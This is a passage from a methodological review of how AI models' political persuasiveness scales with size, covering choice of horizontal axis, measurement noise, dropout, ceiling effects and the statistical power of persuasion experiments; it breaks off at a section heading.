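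A researcher who knows how large the errors are can correct for attenuation by dividing the slope by the ratio in the formula. This removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost precision, because the confidence interval has to widen by at least the same factor. Some random errors don't attenuate the slope, so the formula doesn't apply to them. For example, if a researcher assigns the same size to several closed models, and the log of that size equals the average of their true log sizes, the slope isn't biased even though each individual value is wrong.

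### When only the largest models are wrong

Overestimating every model's size by the same factor shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope, but overestimating only the largest models makes the slope shallower, because the same rise in persuasiveness is spread over a wider range of sizes.

Suppose four models were trained with 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs, and their persuasive effects rise by exactly 1.6 pp at each step. If a researcher overestimates the largest model's compute by a factor of four, the fitted slope falls to 1.33 pp per tenfold increase. The curve also seems to level off, because the last step appears to gain only 1.0 pp per tenfold increase. Underestimating the largest model's compute by the same factor raises the slope to 1.89 pp. Adding similar models would not help if outsiders overestimated the compute of all the largest ones, because the errors would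 all be in the same direction.

Such an error could exaggerate how far Grok-3 falls below the trend. At its estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, Grok-3's measured effect is about 2.3 pp below the pooled line. If the true figure were a quarter of that, the line would predict about 1 pp less, and the shortfall would be only 1.3 pp. There is no specific evidence that the compute estimate is too high, but xAI has not confirmed it, and Grok-3's apparent weakness for its size depends partly on it.

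Researchers can limit the problem by estimating the slope from open models, then checking how much it changes when they add closed models at the lowest and highest plausible sizes. They should raise or lower the size estimates for one developer's models together, since an outsider who misjudges one has probably misjudged the others in the same way.

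## Release date and capability scores as the horizontal axis

Developers keep the sizes of their best models secret, but release dates and scores on standard tests are public. Plotting persuasiveness against release date therefore requires no guesses about chips or parameters. However, the slope, in percentage points per year, includes the effects of everything that changed between releases: training compute, algorithms, training text, post-training, and product features such as web search or a longer default reply.

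### Why the parts of a date trend are hard to separate

Suppose that persuasion depends on compute and on the year of release:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + *h* × year + chance error

Here *b* is the gain from ten times the compute, and *h* is the yearly gain from everything else. If compute grows by the same factor every year, log₁₀(compute) rises by a constant amount *r* per year, and a line fitted to date alone has the slope *b* × *r* + *h*. If all the models follow this trend exactly, we can estimate that sum but not *b* and *h* separately.

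*r* is about 0.65 if growth is about 4.5-fold a year, which is in the range Epoch AI estimated for pre-training. The table shows three ways to produce the same hypothetical rise of 3 pp per year.

| Gain per tenfold compute (pp) | Yearly gain from everything else (pp) | Total rise per year (pp) | Model from the same year with a tenth of the usual compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | on the trend |
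| 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 pp below |
| 4.6 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 pp below |

Only the last column distinguishes the three cases, so a researcher needs models that are unusually large or small for their release date. Without enough of them, a regression on compute and release date estimates both coefficients very imprecisely. If the two variables have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is seven times the uncorrelated value.

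The chat-tuned models in the conversation studies largely avoid this problem. The ten in the first study belong to two families released about five months apart in 2024, but their training compute varies 5,000-fold. The passage of time is therefore unlikely to confound their slope, though other factors may.

### Algorithmic progress

Part of *h* comes from better training methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In the December 2026 statement on Claude's training compute, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

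If a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency helped persuasion as much as six times the compute, the pooled slope of 1.59 pp would imply gains of about 1.2 pp per year from algorithms and 1.0 pp from compute. A line fitted to release date would then rise by 2.3 pp per year, and a line fitted to the compute of the same models would rise by 3.5 pp per tenfold increase. The second slope is more than twice the assumed 1.59 pp because it also includes the effect of better algorithms. The assumption is generous, since the sixfold figure comes from benchmark scores, and a method that mainly improves mathematics or coding may do little for political argument.

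Later models are no longer always trained with more compute. According to Kaplan, some of the 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs advanced the frontier. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both released in February 2025, are estimated to have used more than twice that amount. Even if both estimates were twice the true value, many of the 2026 Claude models would come after these two on a date axis but before them on a compute axis.

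Such reversals are useful because the regression depends on off-trend cases. However, this one compares Anthropic's models with those of OpenAI and xAI, so differences between the companies could be mistaken for the effect of date or compute. A series from one developer with published compute figures would be better evidence.

### The question that release date answers

A date trend suits researchers who want to know how persuasive publicly available models are becoming. Gains from better algorithms and post-training are part of that trend, so there is no reason to remove them. The researcher must still decide whether "available" means the most persuasive model on sale, the most widely used one or an average of all of them, because these can improve at different rates. The date should be the release date of the exact version tested, since GPT-4o became about 3 percentage points more persuasive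 without a change of name.

The trend reflects how fast compute, algorithms and post-training each improved during the period it covers. In the middle row of the table, halving the growth of log compute would reduce the yearly rise from 3.0 to about 2.5 pp. In the bottom row, it would halve the rise. The fitted line is identical in both cases, so it can't show how much slower compute growth would reduce the yearly rise.

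### Generations of Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, published in April 2024, is an early example of this kind of comparison. It tested five models from three generations: two "compact" models, Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and three "frontier" models, Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model used four prompts to write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on less polarized subjects, such as rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument, and the measure of persuasiveness was the average change.

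In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Anthropic called this a scaling trend and concluded that models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable", but gave no parameter counts or compute figures. A later generation can differ in training text, methods and post-training as well as size. Comparing Haiku with Opus, which belong to the same generation, is closer to a test of size, although their post-training may also have differed.

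The ordering by itself is weak evidence. If all five models were equally persuasive and chance alone determined their order, the two compact models would be in order of release half the time and the three frontier models a sixth of the time, so both would happen one time in twelve. The study's main strength is that it used the same claims and rating scale for every model, so changes in the experiment can't explain the differences between generations.

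### Grok 4 in two experiments

When models are tested in separate experiments, differences between the experiments can look like differences in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 in two experiments, one in August 2025 and one in November. Its estimated effect on the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position fell from 0.188 to 0.120 on lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, and from 0.127 to 0.107 on the minimum wage. Unless xAI altered the model in between, something other than Grok 4's persuasiveness must have changed.

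In August, every chatbot argued for lower tuition, but in November some argued against it, depending on the participant's existing view. Grok's effect in November was 0.191 when it argued for lower tuition and 0.049 when it argued against it, averaging 0.120. Its estimated effect when arguing for lower tuition barely changed, from 0.188 in August to 0.191 in November.

The same correction doesn't remove the fall on the minimum wage, where Grok's effect when arguing against the increase went from 0.127 to 0.102. That drop is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The participants also differed. The August chatbots talked to some people who already agreed with them, while the November ones talked only to opponents. The November sample was about three and a half years older on average and began with less support for lower tuition (2.62 compared with 2.83 on a five-point scale).

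Even the direction of the change depends on how the researchers count opinions. On the full five-point scale, with the side held constant, Grok's effect rose from 0.512 to 0.570 on tuition and from 0.460 to 0.558 on the minimum wage. Only the full scale registers moves from strong to mild disagreement, and such moves may matter more when every participant starts out opposed.

### Using a repeated model as an anchor

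A model tested in both experiments can serve as an anchor. If its estimate changes although the model has not, the change is a measure of how much the experiments differ, and the researcher can subtract it:

corrected gain = (new model − anchor, later experiment) − (old model − anchor, earlier experiment)

The table applies this to the developers' other models, using only conversations on the same side of each issue.

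| Models | Issue | August | November | Change | Change minus Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Tuition | 0.224 | 0.314 | +0.090 | +0.087 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 | Tuition | 0.209 | 0.252 | +0.043 | +0.040 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Tuition | 0.190 | 0.225 | +0.035 | +0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Minimum wage | 0.159 | 0.162 | +0.003 | +0.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 | Minimum wage | 0.141 | 0.134 | −0.007 | +0.018 |
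| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Minimum wage | 0.117 | 0.140 | +0.023 | +0.048 |

All six corrected changes are positive, but the published averages for tuition fell. The average effect of the four models was 0.203 in August and 0.156 in November, so to a researcher who compared these averages directly, the November set of three newer models and an unchanged one would have appeared less persuasive than the August set.

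The six corrected gains are not independent evidence of progress, because a chance error in the estimate for Grok would shift all three results on an issue together. On tuition, the standard error of Grok's change is about 0.026. Only Claude's gain on tuition is more than twice its standard error, even by a conservative calculation that treats the errors as independent. The Gemini comparison also changes both the generation and the class of model, since Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models.

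The correction assumes that a new design changes every model's effect by the same amount. The November results give a reason to doubt this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.123 ahead of Grok when arguing for lower tuition but only 0.022 ahead when arguing against it. Two anchors of different strength would test the assumption. If the stronger anchor's estimate changes more than the weaker one's, subtracting a constant is wrong.

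Open-weight models make the best anchors because researchers can keep a copy of the parameters and run the identical model years later, whereas a developer can update or withdraw a commercial model.

### Adjusting for different participants

Researchers can also weight an older sample to resemble a newer one. Chen and colleagues did this with their earlier study of a human campaign video against the minimum wage, in which the video's effect was 0.097. When they gave more weight to participants who resembled the August sample in characteristics such as age, party and earlier opinions, the estimate fell to 0.059. The AI models' average effect in August was 0.136, so the adjustment roughly doubled AI's lead over the video, from 0.039 to 0.077.

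A change that large shows that an unadjusted comparison between studies could depend heavily on who took part. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that both studies recorded, so differences in participants' familiarity with chatbots, for example, would remain if neither study recorded it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. They base this partly on a comparison with their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, whereas the newer models outperformed campaign videos. They didn't include Claude 3.5 in the new experiments, so they can't compare it with the newer models on the same participants. For tuition, they tested the human video alongside the AI models in August (0.135 for the video, 0.203 for the models). This is good evidence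 that those models beat that video, but weaker evidence of how much AI had improved.

### Old and new models against human experts

The 2026 project that compared AI with debaters and canvassers included an even wider range of model generations. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 462* that Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the most persuasive, ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues also call Opus 4.6 the consistently best-performing model.

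Newer models aren't always more persuasive. Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, months before GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, yet was more persuasive than either. The developer may matter more than a few months of progress. If so, a trend by release date would depend on which companies' models a study included.

Differences between the older and newer models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, could also partly reflect when each was tested, because the six models can't all have been available throughout. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three studies in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. At least half of those conversations had therefore taken place by about November 2025, before Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20 came out.

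The first three studies reduce this risk by using the same ten issues and the same kind of control conversation, and the researchers found no meaningful variation in the results between studies. AI's average effect was 13.9 pp across the first two studies. In the third, adding AI's 5.9 pp lead to the professional canvassers' effect of 6.9 pp implies an effect of about 12.8 pp for AI. These averages show no sign of an increase over the period, but they combine several models and can't replace separate estimates for each model generation.

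These results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier conversation studies, in which the later version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 pp, because the newer conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and covered ten issues instead of hundreds. Both projects tested GPT-4o, so it could serve as an anchor if the researchers used the same version. The version matters because the 3 pp difference between GPT-4o's two releases is larger than the gap between 11.8 and 13.9 pp.

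### A capability index built from benchmarks

Instead of a date, a researcher can use a score that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In a simple version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *s* is 1, a model one unit more able scores 73%, and one two units more able scores 88%.

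*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that the index can compare models even when they have taken different tests. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, much as Grok 4 links the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The index can therefore cover old models that predate the hardest tests and new models for which the easy tests are no longer informative.

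A plot of persuasiveness can bend because of the choice of horizontal axis, without any change in the process behind persuasion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If persuasiveness increased by a constant amount per index point, its slope against release date would almost double in 2024. If it increased steadily with time, its slope against the index would fall by almost half.

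A capability index reflects progress from both compute and algorithms, and it works for closed models. The slope of persuasiveness against the index shows whether models that do better on benchmarks are also more persuasive. It does not isolate the effect of making a model larger, because post-training also raises benchmark scores. Training on material that resembles the tests raises a model's score without necessarily making it more persuasive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this kind of training distorts comparisons. If developers do more of it with their newest models, the slope will be too shallow. Training that improves both benchmark scores and persuasiveness could make the slope too steep as an estimate of the effect of pre-training.

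A model's settings can also differ between the benchmark and the persuasion experiment. A developer may report a benchmark score from a model that reasoned for several minutes, while the experiment used the same model with quick replies. The score then describes a more capable system than the one tested for persuasion. The scores are also estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's index value, for example, is 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Random error in these scores can flatten the slope, as it does with estimated compute.

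Another candidate is the rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted this rating from release date, then used it to predict scores on software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. The rating has a drawback for studying persuasion because a confident, well-organized reply may win votes for the same reasons that it changes opinions. A strong correlation between rating and persuasiveness would then show that people respond to similar qualities in both settings, and might reveal little about the role of reasoning or knowledge.

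### Pre-training loss

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It falls with more compute, but also with better algorithms and training text, so it reflects improvements that a count of FLOPs does not. Researchers measure it before post-training, so reinforcement learning and chat-tuning can't affect it.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Plotting persuasiveness against release date would therefore give a very different picture of 2026 from plotting it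 against loss, even if persuasiveness were measured perfectly.

Using loss as the horizontal axis of a persuasion curve would remove the errors from counting all FLOPs as equally productive. It would leave post-training fully confounded, because two models with the same loss can argue very differently after post-training. The results would also depend on the test text, since a model that predicts OpenAI's code better may not necessarily know more about tuition policy. Losses from different developers are comparable only if they are measured on the same text in the same units.

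### Observational scaling laws

In a controlled scaling study, researchers train a series of models that differ only in size and compute. An observational scaling law instead uses existing models from many families and relates their performance on one task to their general capability, so it can include larger models than most researchers could afford to train.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used both approaches to study how well models predict people's survey answers, behaviour in psychology experiments and later life. For the controlled part, they evaluated 85 models with the same architecture and training text. The models had between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters and took 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs to train. For each compute budget, the researchers found the best balance of parameters and tokens, then fitted

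log(loss) = *α* + *β* × log(compute)

Here the loss measures errors on the social task itself. It fell steadily as compute increased, and compute explained 97% of the variation for psychology experiments, 88% for later life outcomes and 85% for survey answers.

For the observational part, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They reduced the models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and other skills to their first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. They also used these models to fit a line or S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. They combined this fit with the controlled results to forecast loss from compute, and then accuracy from loss.

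The correlation between general capability and social prediction ranged from about 0 to 0.85, depending on the task. It was weaker for populations that appear less in English web text. Some tasks, such as matching people's aversion to risk, barely improved with scale, and fine-tuning models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters didn't change that. A general capability score can therefore predict performance well on one social task and poorly on another, so persuasion has to be tested separately.

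The method only partly applies to persuasion experiments. Ziems and colleagues chose tasks with a fixed set of answers, so a computer can calculate the loss directly. Researchers could also plot persuasive effects against a principal component, but they would still have to measure each effect on people. Ziems and colleagues also used base models, partly because post-training reduces the variety of opinions a model produces. A persuasion experiment normally needs models that follow instructions, so the models would again differ in post-training unless the researchers tuned every model themselves.

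### What each axis holds constant

Two models with the same value on one axis can differ widely on another. For each axis, the table lists the confounds that are removed by comparing models with equal values and those that can still distort the comparison.

| Horizontal axis | What is equal at the same point | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | Operations used in pre-training | Algorithms, training text, post-training, product design |
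| Release date | Time of release | Compute, the developer's methods, post-training, product design |
| Benchmark index or principal component | Average performance on the chosen tests | Skills the tests miss, training aimed at the tests, persuasive style, safety training |
| Pre-training loss | Prediction of the chosen text | Knowledge of other subjects, all post-training, product design |

Including several of these measures in one regression may not isolate the effect of size. Adjusting for a capability score can remove part of the benefit of compute, just as adjusting for task completion could in the single-message experiment.

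Researchers could better separate the effect of size from progress over time by taking several generations of open models, each in several sizes, giving them all the same chat-tuning and testing them in one experiment. The slope within a generation would estimate the effect of size, and the difference between generations at equal compute would estimate the effect of newer algorithms and training text. Because the researchers would do the chat-tuning themselves, neither estimate would include changes in developers' post-training, though any instruction data that developers had mixed into pre-training could still affect both.

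## Noise in the persuasive effect estimated for each model

Each point on a scaling curve can also be too high or too low, because researchers estimate a model's persuasive effect from a limited number of people and texts. For the smallest models in the single-message experiment, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, more than half of the 2.9-point gain associated with a tenfold increase in parameters.

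### The number of readers behind each point

The standard error of the difference between a model's readers and the control group is

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*₀)

where *s* is the standard deviation of opinions within a group, *n* is the number of people who read the model's messages and *n*₀ is the size of the control group. About 19,500 people read an AI message and 5,200 read nothing, but the 14 smallest models shared only a quarter of the AI readers.

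Two measures of fit that Hackenburg and colleagues published, the AIC and the BIC, reveal the approximate value of *s*. For a curve with *k* fitted quantities and *N* people,

BIC − AIC = *k* × (ln *N* − 2)

AIC = *N* × (ln(2π*s*²) + 1) + 2*k*

For the straight line on a logarithmic axis, *k* is 3 and the difference is 23.63, which gives an *N* of about 19,500, matching the number of AI readers. The AIC of 187,915 gives an *s* of 30 pp. Part of this spread comes from differences in how popular the ten proposals are. The persuasive effects come from comparisons within a proposal, adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge, so the relevant *s* is probably between 25 and 30 pp. The table uses an assumed value of 27 pp.

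| Models | Number of models | Readers per model | Readers per message | Error from sampling people (pp) | Error from sampling messages (pp) | Combined standard error (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 | 348 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 812 | 27 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 70 and 72 billion, and the two commercial models | 4 | 2,436 | 81 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

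The 95% interval for one of the smallest models extends about 3.2 pp in each direction. On the fitted line, an interval that wide covers more than a hundredfold difference in parameters, so a single small model's estimate is weak evidence of where the curve lies.

### Thirty messages out of all a model might write

Each model wrote 30 messages, and running the same prompts again would have produced different ones, some more persuasive and some less. The standard deviation between messages on the same proposal is 3.42 pp, so an average over 30 messages has a standard error of 3.42/√30, or 0.62 pp.

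Psychologists face the same problem when participants respond to a set of words, pictures or stories. Westfall, Kenny and Judd's *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (2014) explains that conventional power calculations are wrong for such studies because they ignore random variation among the stimuli. Adding readers reduces only the error from sampling readers, so the error from using 30 messages would stay at 0.62 pp even with unlimited readers. For the four largest models, the two errors are already about equal, and doubling the number of readers per model would lower the combined standard error only from 0.91 to 0.82 pp.

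Extra messages would have helped more and cost almost nothing. If each of a commercial model's 2,436 readers had seen a different message, the standard error would have been about 0.67 pp. The researchers could not then have measured how much messages differ, because with one reader per message they couldn't tell a persuasive message from an easily persuaded reader. Conversation studies get this benefit automatically because the model writes new text for every participant. The variation in its writing is then part of the spread in people's answers, which the usual standard error takes into account.

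A replication that reused the same 720 messages would also repeat any error caused by a model's messages happening to be more or less persuasive than usual. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recommend using new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study used.

The meta-regression separates real differences between messages from chance by comparing the variation in their estimated effects to the variation expected from sampling alone. Messages from a commercial model had about 81 readers each, so their estimated effects on one proposal would have a standard deviation of about 3.0 pp even if they were all equally persuasive. Real variation of 3.42 pp raises that to 4.5 pp. With 12 readers per message, the same real variation is harder to detect because it raises the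 standard deviation only from 7.9 to 8.6 pp.

Most of the information about variation between messages therefore comes from the larger models, but the regression uses the same estimate of that variation, 3.42 pp, for every model. Messages from small models, some of which were incoherent, may have varied more. If the true variation for a small model were 6 pp, the model's combined standard error would be about 1.9 pp instead of 1.6 pp.

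### Differences between proposals and between models

The persuasive effect varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp. With ten proposals, this variation adds an error of 0.73 pp to an estimate of how persuasive the models are on political issues in general. This is the largest part of the uncertainty in the average effect of 5.77 pp, whose published interval implies a standard error of 0.87 pp. However, every model wrote about the same ten proposals, so if people were unusually easy to persuade on those proposals, the estimates for all the models would rise together and the slope with model size would not change.

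The standard deviation of 0.98 pp reflects real differences between models of the same size, such as in their training text, rather than measurement error. Even with unlimited readers and messages, a typical model would be about 1 pp above or below the line. The estimate of 0.98 pp is imprecise, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.77 pp.

These real differences limit how much weight a well-measured model should get in the regression, because even an exactly known effect is only one example of what a model of that size can do. A commercial model had seven times as many readers as a small one, but by a rough calculation it gets only about twice the weight.

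### Noisy points at the end of the axis

The smallest models have the noisiest estimates and also lie at one end of the logarithmic axis, where an error tilts the line most. In an unweighted regression, an error of *e* in one model's persuasive effect changes the slope by

*e* × (*x* − *x̄*) / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

where *x* is the logarithm of that model's size, *x̄* is the average over all models, and the sum runs over all models. An overestimate of 1.6 pp for Pythia-70M lowers the slope by about 0.16 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. The same error for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is near the middle of the axis, changes the slope by less than 0.01 pp. Weighting by precision reduces Pythia-70M's influence by about a fifth.

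The slope is much more precise than the individual points because the errors in the 24 models' estimates partly cancel. The errors in the table and the real differences between models of equal size would give the slope a standard error of about 0.35 pp. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.7 pp, and most of the difference comes from the slope varying between proposals. More readers for each model would therefore have reduced the scatter in the points but made the slope only modestly more precise.

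### Errors that models share

All models share a control group of about 520 people per proposal. Over ten proposals, this group adds an error of about 0.37 percentage points to each model's estimated effect.

This shared error makes the average persuasive effect less certain but cancels out of comparisons between models. A regression that treated the errors as independent would therefore understate the uncertainty in the line's height and slightly overstate the uncertainty in its slope. Each model's error bar on a plot also includes the control group's error, so two bars can overlap even when the models' effects differ significantly.

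One of the experiment's best-known results is that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. This is weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive. The standard error of the gap between Qwen1.5-7B and a commercial model is about 1.8 pp, including the errors from readers and messages but not the control group's error. The estimated gap would therefore have to reach about 3.5 pp to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 2.9 pp, the gain for a tenfold increase in size, the estimate would fall short of significance more often than not.

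Each conversation study had its own control group. The third study's control group had only 1,074 people, compared with about 2,700 for each version of GPT-4o without the reward model. Chance error in that group would have shifted the estimated effects of all the study's models together, but the separate intercept for each study absorbs the shift.

### Asking for opinions beforehand

Someone who has opposed foreign aid for years will probably still oppose it after 200 words in its favour. Adjusting for the opinions that people gave beforehand therefore removes much of the variation in their answers, and the standard deviation that matters falls to

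*s* × √(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between opinions before and after. With an *r* of 0.8, 27 pp becomes about 16 pp, and each participant provides as much information as nearly three did without the adjustment.

The conversation studies used this method, and their standard errors imply a remaining standard deviation of roughly 16 pp. In the first study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of Qwen1.5-0.5B from 742 people, with a standard error of 0.64 pp, and the effect of GPT-4o from 6,900 people, with a standard error of 0.26 pp. The single-message experiment adjusted only for traits such as party and ideology, which are much worse predictors of a person's view of a particular proposal.

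Asking people's opinions beforehand would have lowered the combined standard error for a small model in the single-message experiment from about 1.6 to 1.1 pp. For the commercial models, it would have fallen only from 0.9 to 0.7 pp, because adjusting for earlier opinions doesn't reduce the random variation from which messages a model happened to write. However, people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, which would shrink the measured effects and therefore the slope.

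### Dropout that depends on the model

Dropout can bias the estimates in a way that recruiting more participants would not fix. The 2024 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that dropout in the single-message experiment differed significantly between groups (p = 0.011), but that the difference was no longer significant when they excluded Pythia-70M.

The bias from dropout is approximately the share of people who left multiplied by the difference between their opinions and those of the people who stayed. Even if the 2.17% of Pythia-70M's readers who left would have answered 50 points lower than the rest, the model's estimated effect would be only about 1.1 pp too high, and the slope about 0.1 pp too shallow.

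Dropout was a larger problem in the first conversation study, and it was highest for the smallest models.

| Group | People assigned | Left before the final questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 742 | 10.6% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 734 | 5.7% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 788 | 4.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1,184 | 3.9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 1,168 | 2.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 1,177 | 2.4% |
| Control | 6,098 | 3.1% |

Dropout did not always fall as model size increased. It was 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and in the second study it was 4.9% for GPT-4.5, about twice the rate for GPT-4o.

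The pooled slope barely changed when Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion. But people who abandoned a frustrating conversation might have turned against the model's position. If those who quit talking to Qwen1.5-0.5B would have moved 10 points away from its position, its effect would be about zero instead of 1.2 pp, and an unweighted line through the ten chat-tuned models would be about 0.2 pp steeper per tenfold increase in compute. If dropout biases the measured slope, it probably makes it a little too shallow.

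### Limited room on the scale

A person who starts at 95 on a 0–100 scale can move only 5 points towards full agreement. Both projects chose issues on which average opinion was moderate, but the average can be 50 even when many people are at the extremes. In the single-message experiment, answers had a standard deviation of about 29 pp, roughly what they would have if spread evenly over the whole scale, so a fair number of participants were probably close to one end.

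The scale's upper limit reduces the measured effect of persuasive models more than that of weak ones. Suppose one model would move everyone by 4 points and another by 12 if there were no limit, but the scale ends at 100 and a fifth of participants start at 95. The weaker model still moves participants by an average of 4 points. The stronger one moves most people by 12 points but the fifth near the top by only 5, for an average of 10.6. The measured difference is 6.6 points instead of 8, so the estimated slope is about a sixth too shallow.

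Starting opinion mattered in the conversation studies. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 9.4 pp among everyone. One likely reason is that people who disagreed had more room to move up the scale. Another is that people who already agree may have heard the arguments before. Fitting a separate slope for people who began well below the top of the scale would show how much that upper limit affects the results. This isn't possible for the single-message experiment, because it didn't record opinions beforehand.

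### Singling out the top model

Picking the model with the highest estimate exaggerates its persuasiveness, just as picking the best prompt does. The exaggeration grows with the noise in the estimates and with the number of models compared. If the models are equally persuasive, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.56 standard errors when comparing two models and by 1.16 when comparing five.

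Hackenburg and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the reference for their direct comparisons because it had the higher estimate of the two commercial models. If the two models were really equally persuasive, choosing the higher estimate would overstate Claude 3 Opus's persuasiveness by about 0.5 percentage points. This bias works against the researchers' conclusion because it makes smaller models look further behind.

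Qwen1.5-7B stood out among five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters because its estimate was close to those of the commercial models, but singling it out for that reason can overstate its persuasiveness. If all five were equally persuasive, noise would make the highest estimate about 1.8 percentage points (pp) too high on average. In the first conversation study, where the estimates were much more precise, Qwen1.5-7B had an effect of 5.4 pp and GPT-4o had an effect of 8.4 pp. The format and post-training were different, so this doesn't contradict the single-message result, but some of Qwen1.5-7B's high estimate for single messages may have been luck.

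Selection would also distort a curve drawn through only the best model at each size. With five small models measured noisily and two large ones measured well, the small end would be about 1.8 pp too high and the large end about 0.5 pp too high, so the gap between them would look 1.3 pp smaller than it is.

One remedy is to move each estimate towards the fitted line according to how noisy it is. The share of a model's distance from the line that is likely to be real is

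*d*² / (*d*² + *u*²)

where *d* is the standard deviation of real differences between models of the same size and *u* is the standard error of the model's own estimate, leaving out the shared control group. With a *d* of 0.98 pp and a *u* of 1.58 pp, the share for a small model is 28%. If its estimate is 4 pp above the line, the best guess is that the model itself is only 1.1 pp above it.

Another remedy is to measure the winner again with new participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar to estimate the greatest persuasive effect their conversation studies could produce. They trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the AI model, prompt, post-training and personalization, and predicted the change in each conversation without using that conversation's outcome. They then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. It was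 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation. Because a conversation's own outcome could not affect whether it was selected, the estimate avoids most of the exaggeration that comes from picking the conversations with the largest observed changes.

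## The number of models, issues and participants needed to detect a slope

A slope can remain uncertain even with tens of thousands of participants, because it is estimated across models, and an experiment may include only ten or twenty of them. Its precision depends on how far the models scatter around the fitted line, how widely their sizes are spread, and how many issues and model families the study covers.

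### The standard error of a slope

An error of *e* in one model's persuasive effect changes an unweighted slope by *e* × (*x* − *x̄*) / *S*, where *x* and *x̄* are the log size and its average, as before, and *S* is the squared spread, the sum of (*x* − *x̄*)² over all models. If the models' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation *σ*, the variances of these changes add up to *σ*² × *S* / *S*², so

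standard error of the slope = *σ* / √*S*

The scatter *σ* comes from the sampling error *u* in each model's estimate and the real differences *d* between models of the same size. They combine as *σ*² = *d*² + *u*², and recruiting more participants reduces only *u*. If *d* and *u* are both 1 pp, ten times as many participants would reduce *σ* from 1.41 to 1.05 pp and the slope's standard error by a quarter. Ten times as many models over the same range of sizes would reduce the standard error by two-thirds.

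The squared spread, *S*, depends heavily on the models at the ends of the range. For the ten chat-tuned models in the first conversation study, *S* is about 11 when *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The smallest and largest models contribute 63% of *S*. The five models between 1.7 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs contribute only 5%, so the slope would be almost as precise without them. Putting five models at each end of the range would triple *S* and reduce the standard error by more than 40%, but the study could no longer show whether the curve bends in between.

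### The smallest slope a study can reliably detect

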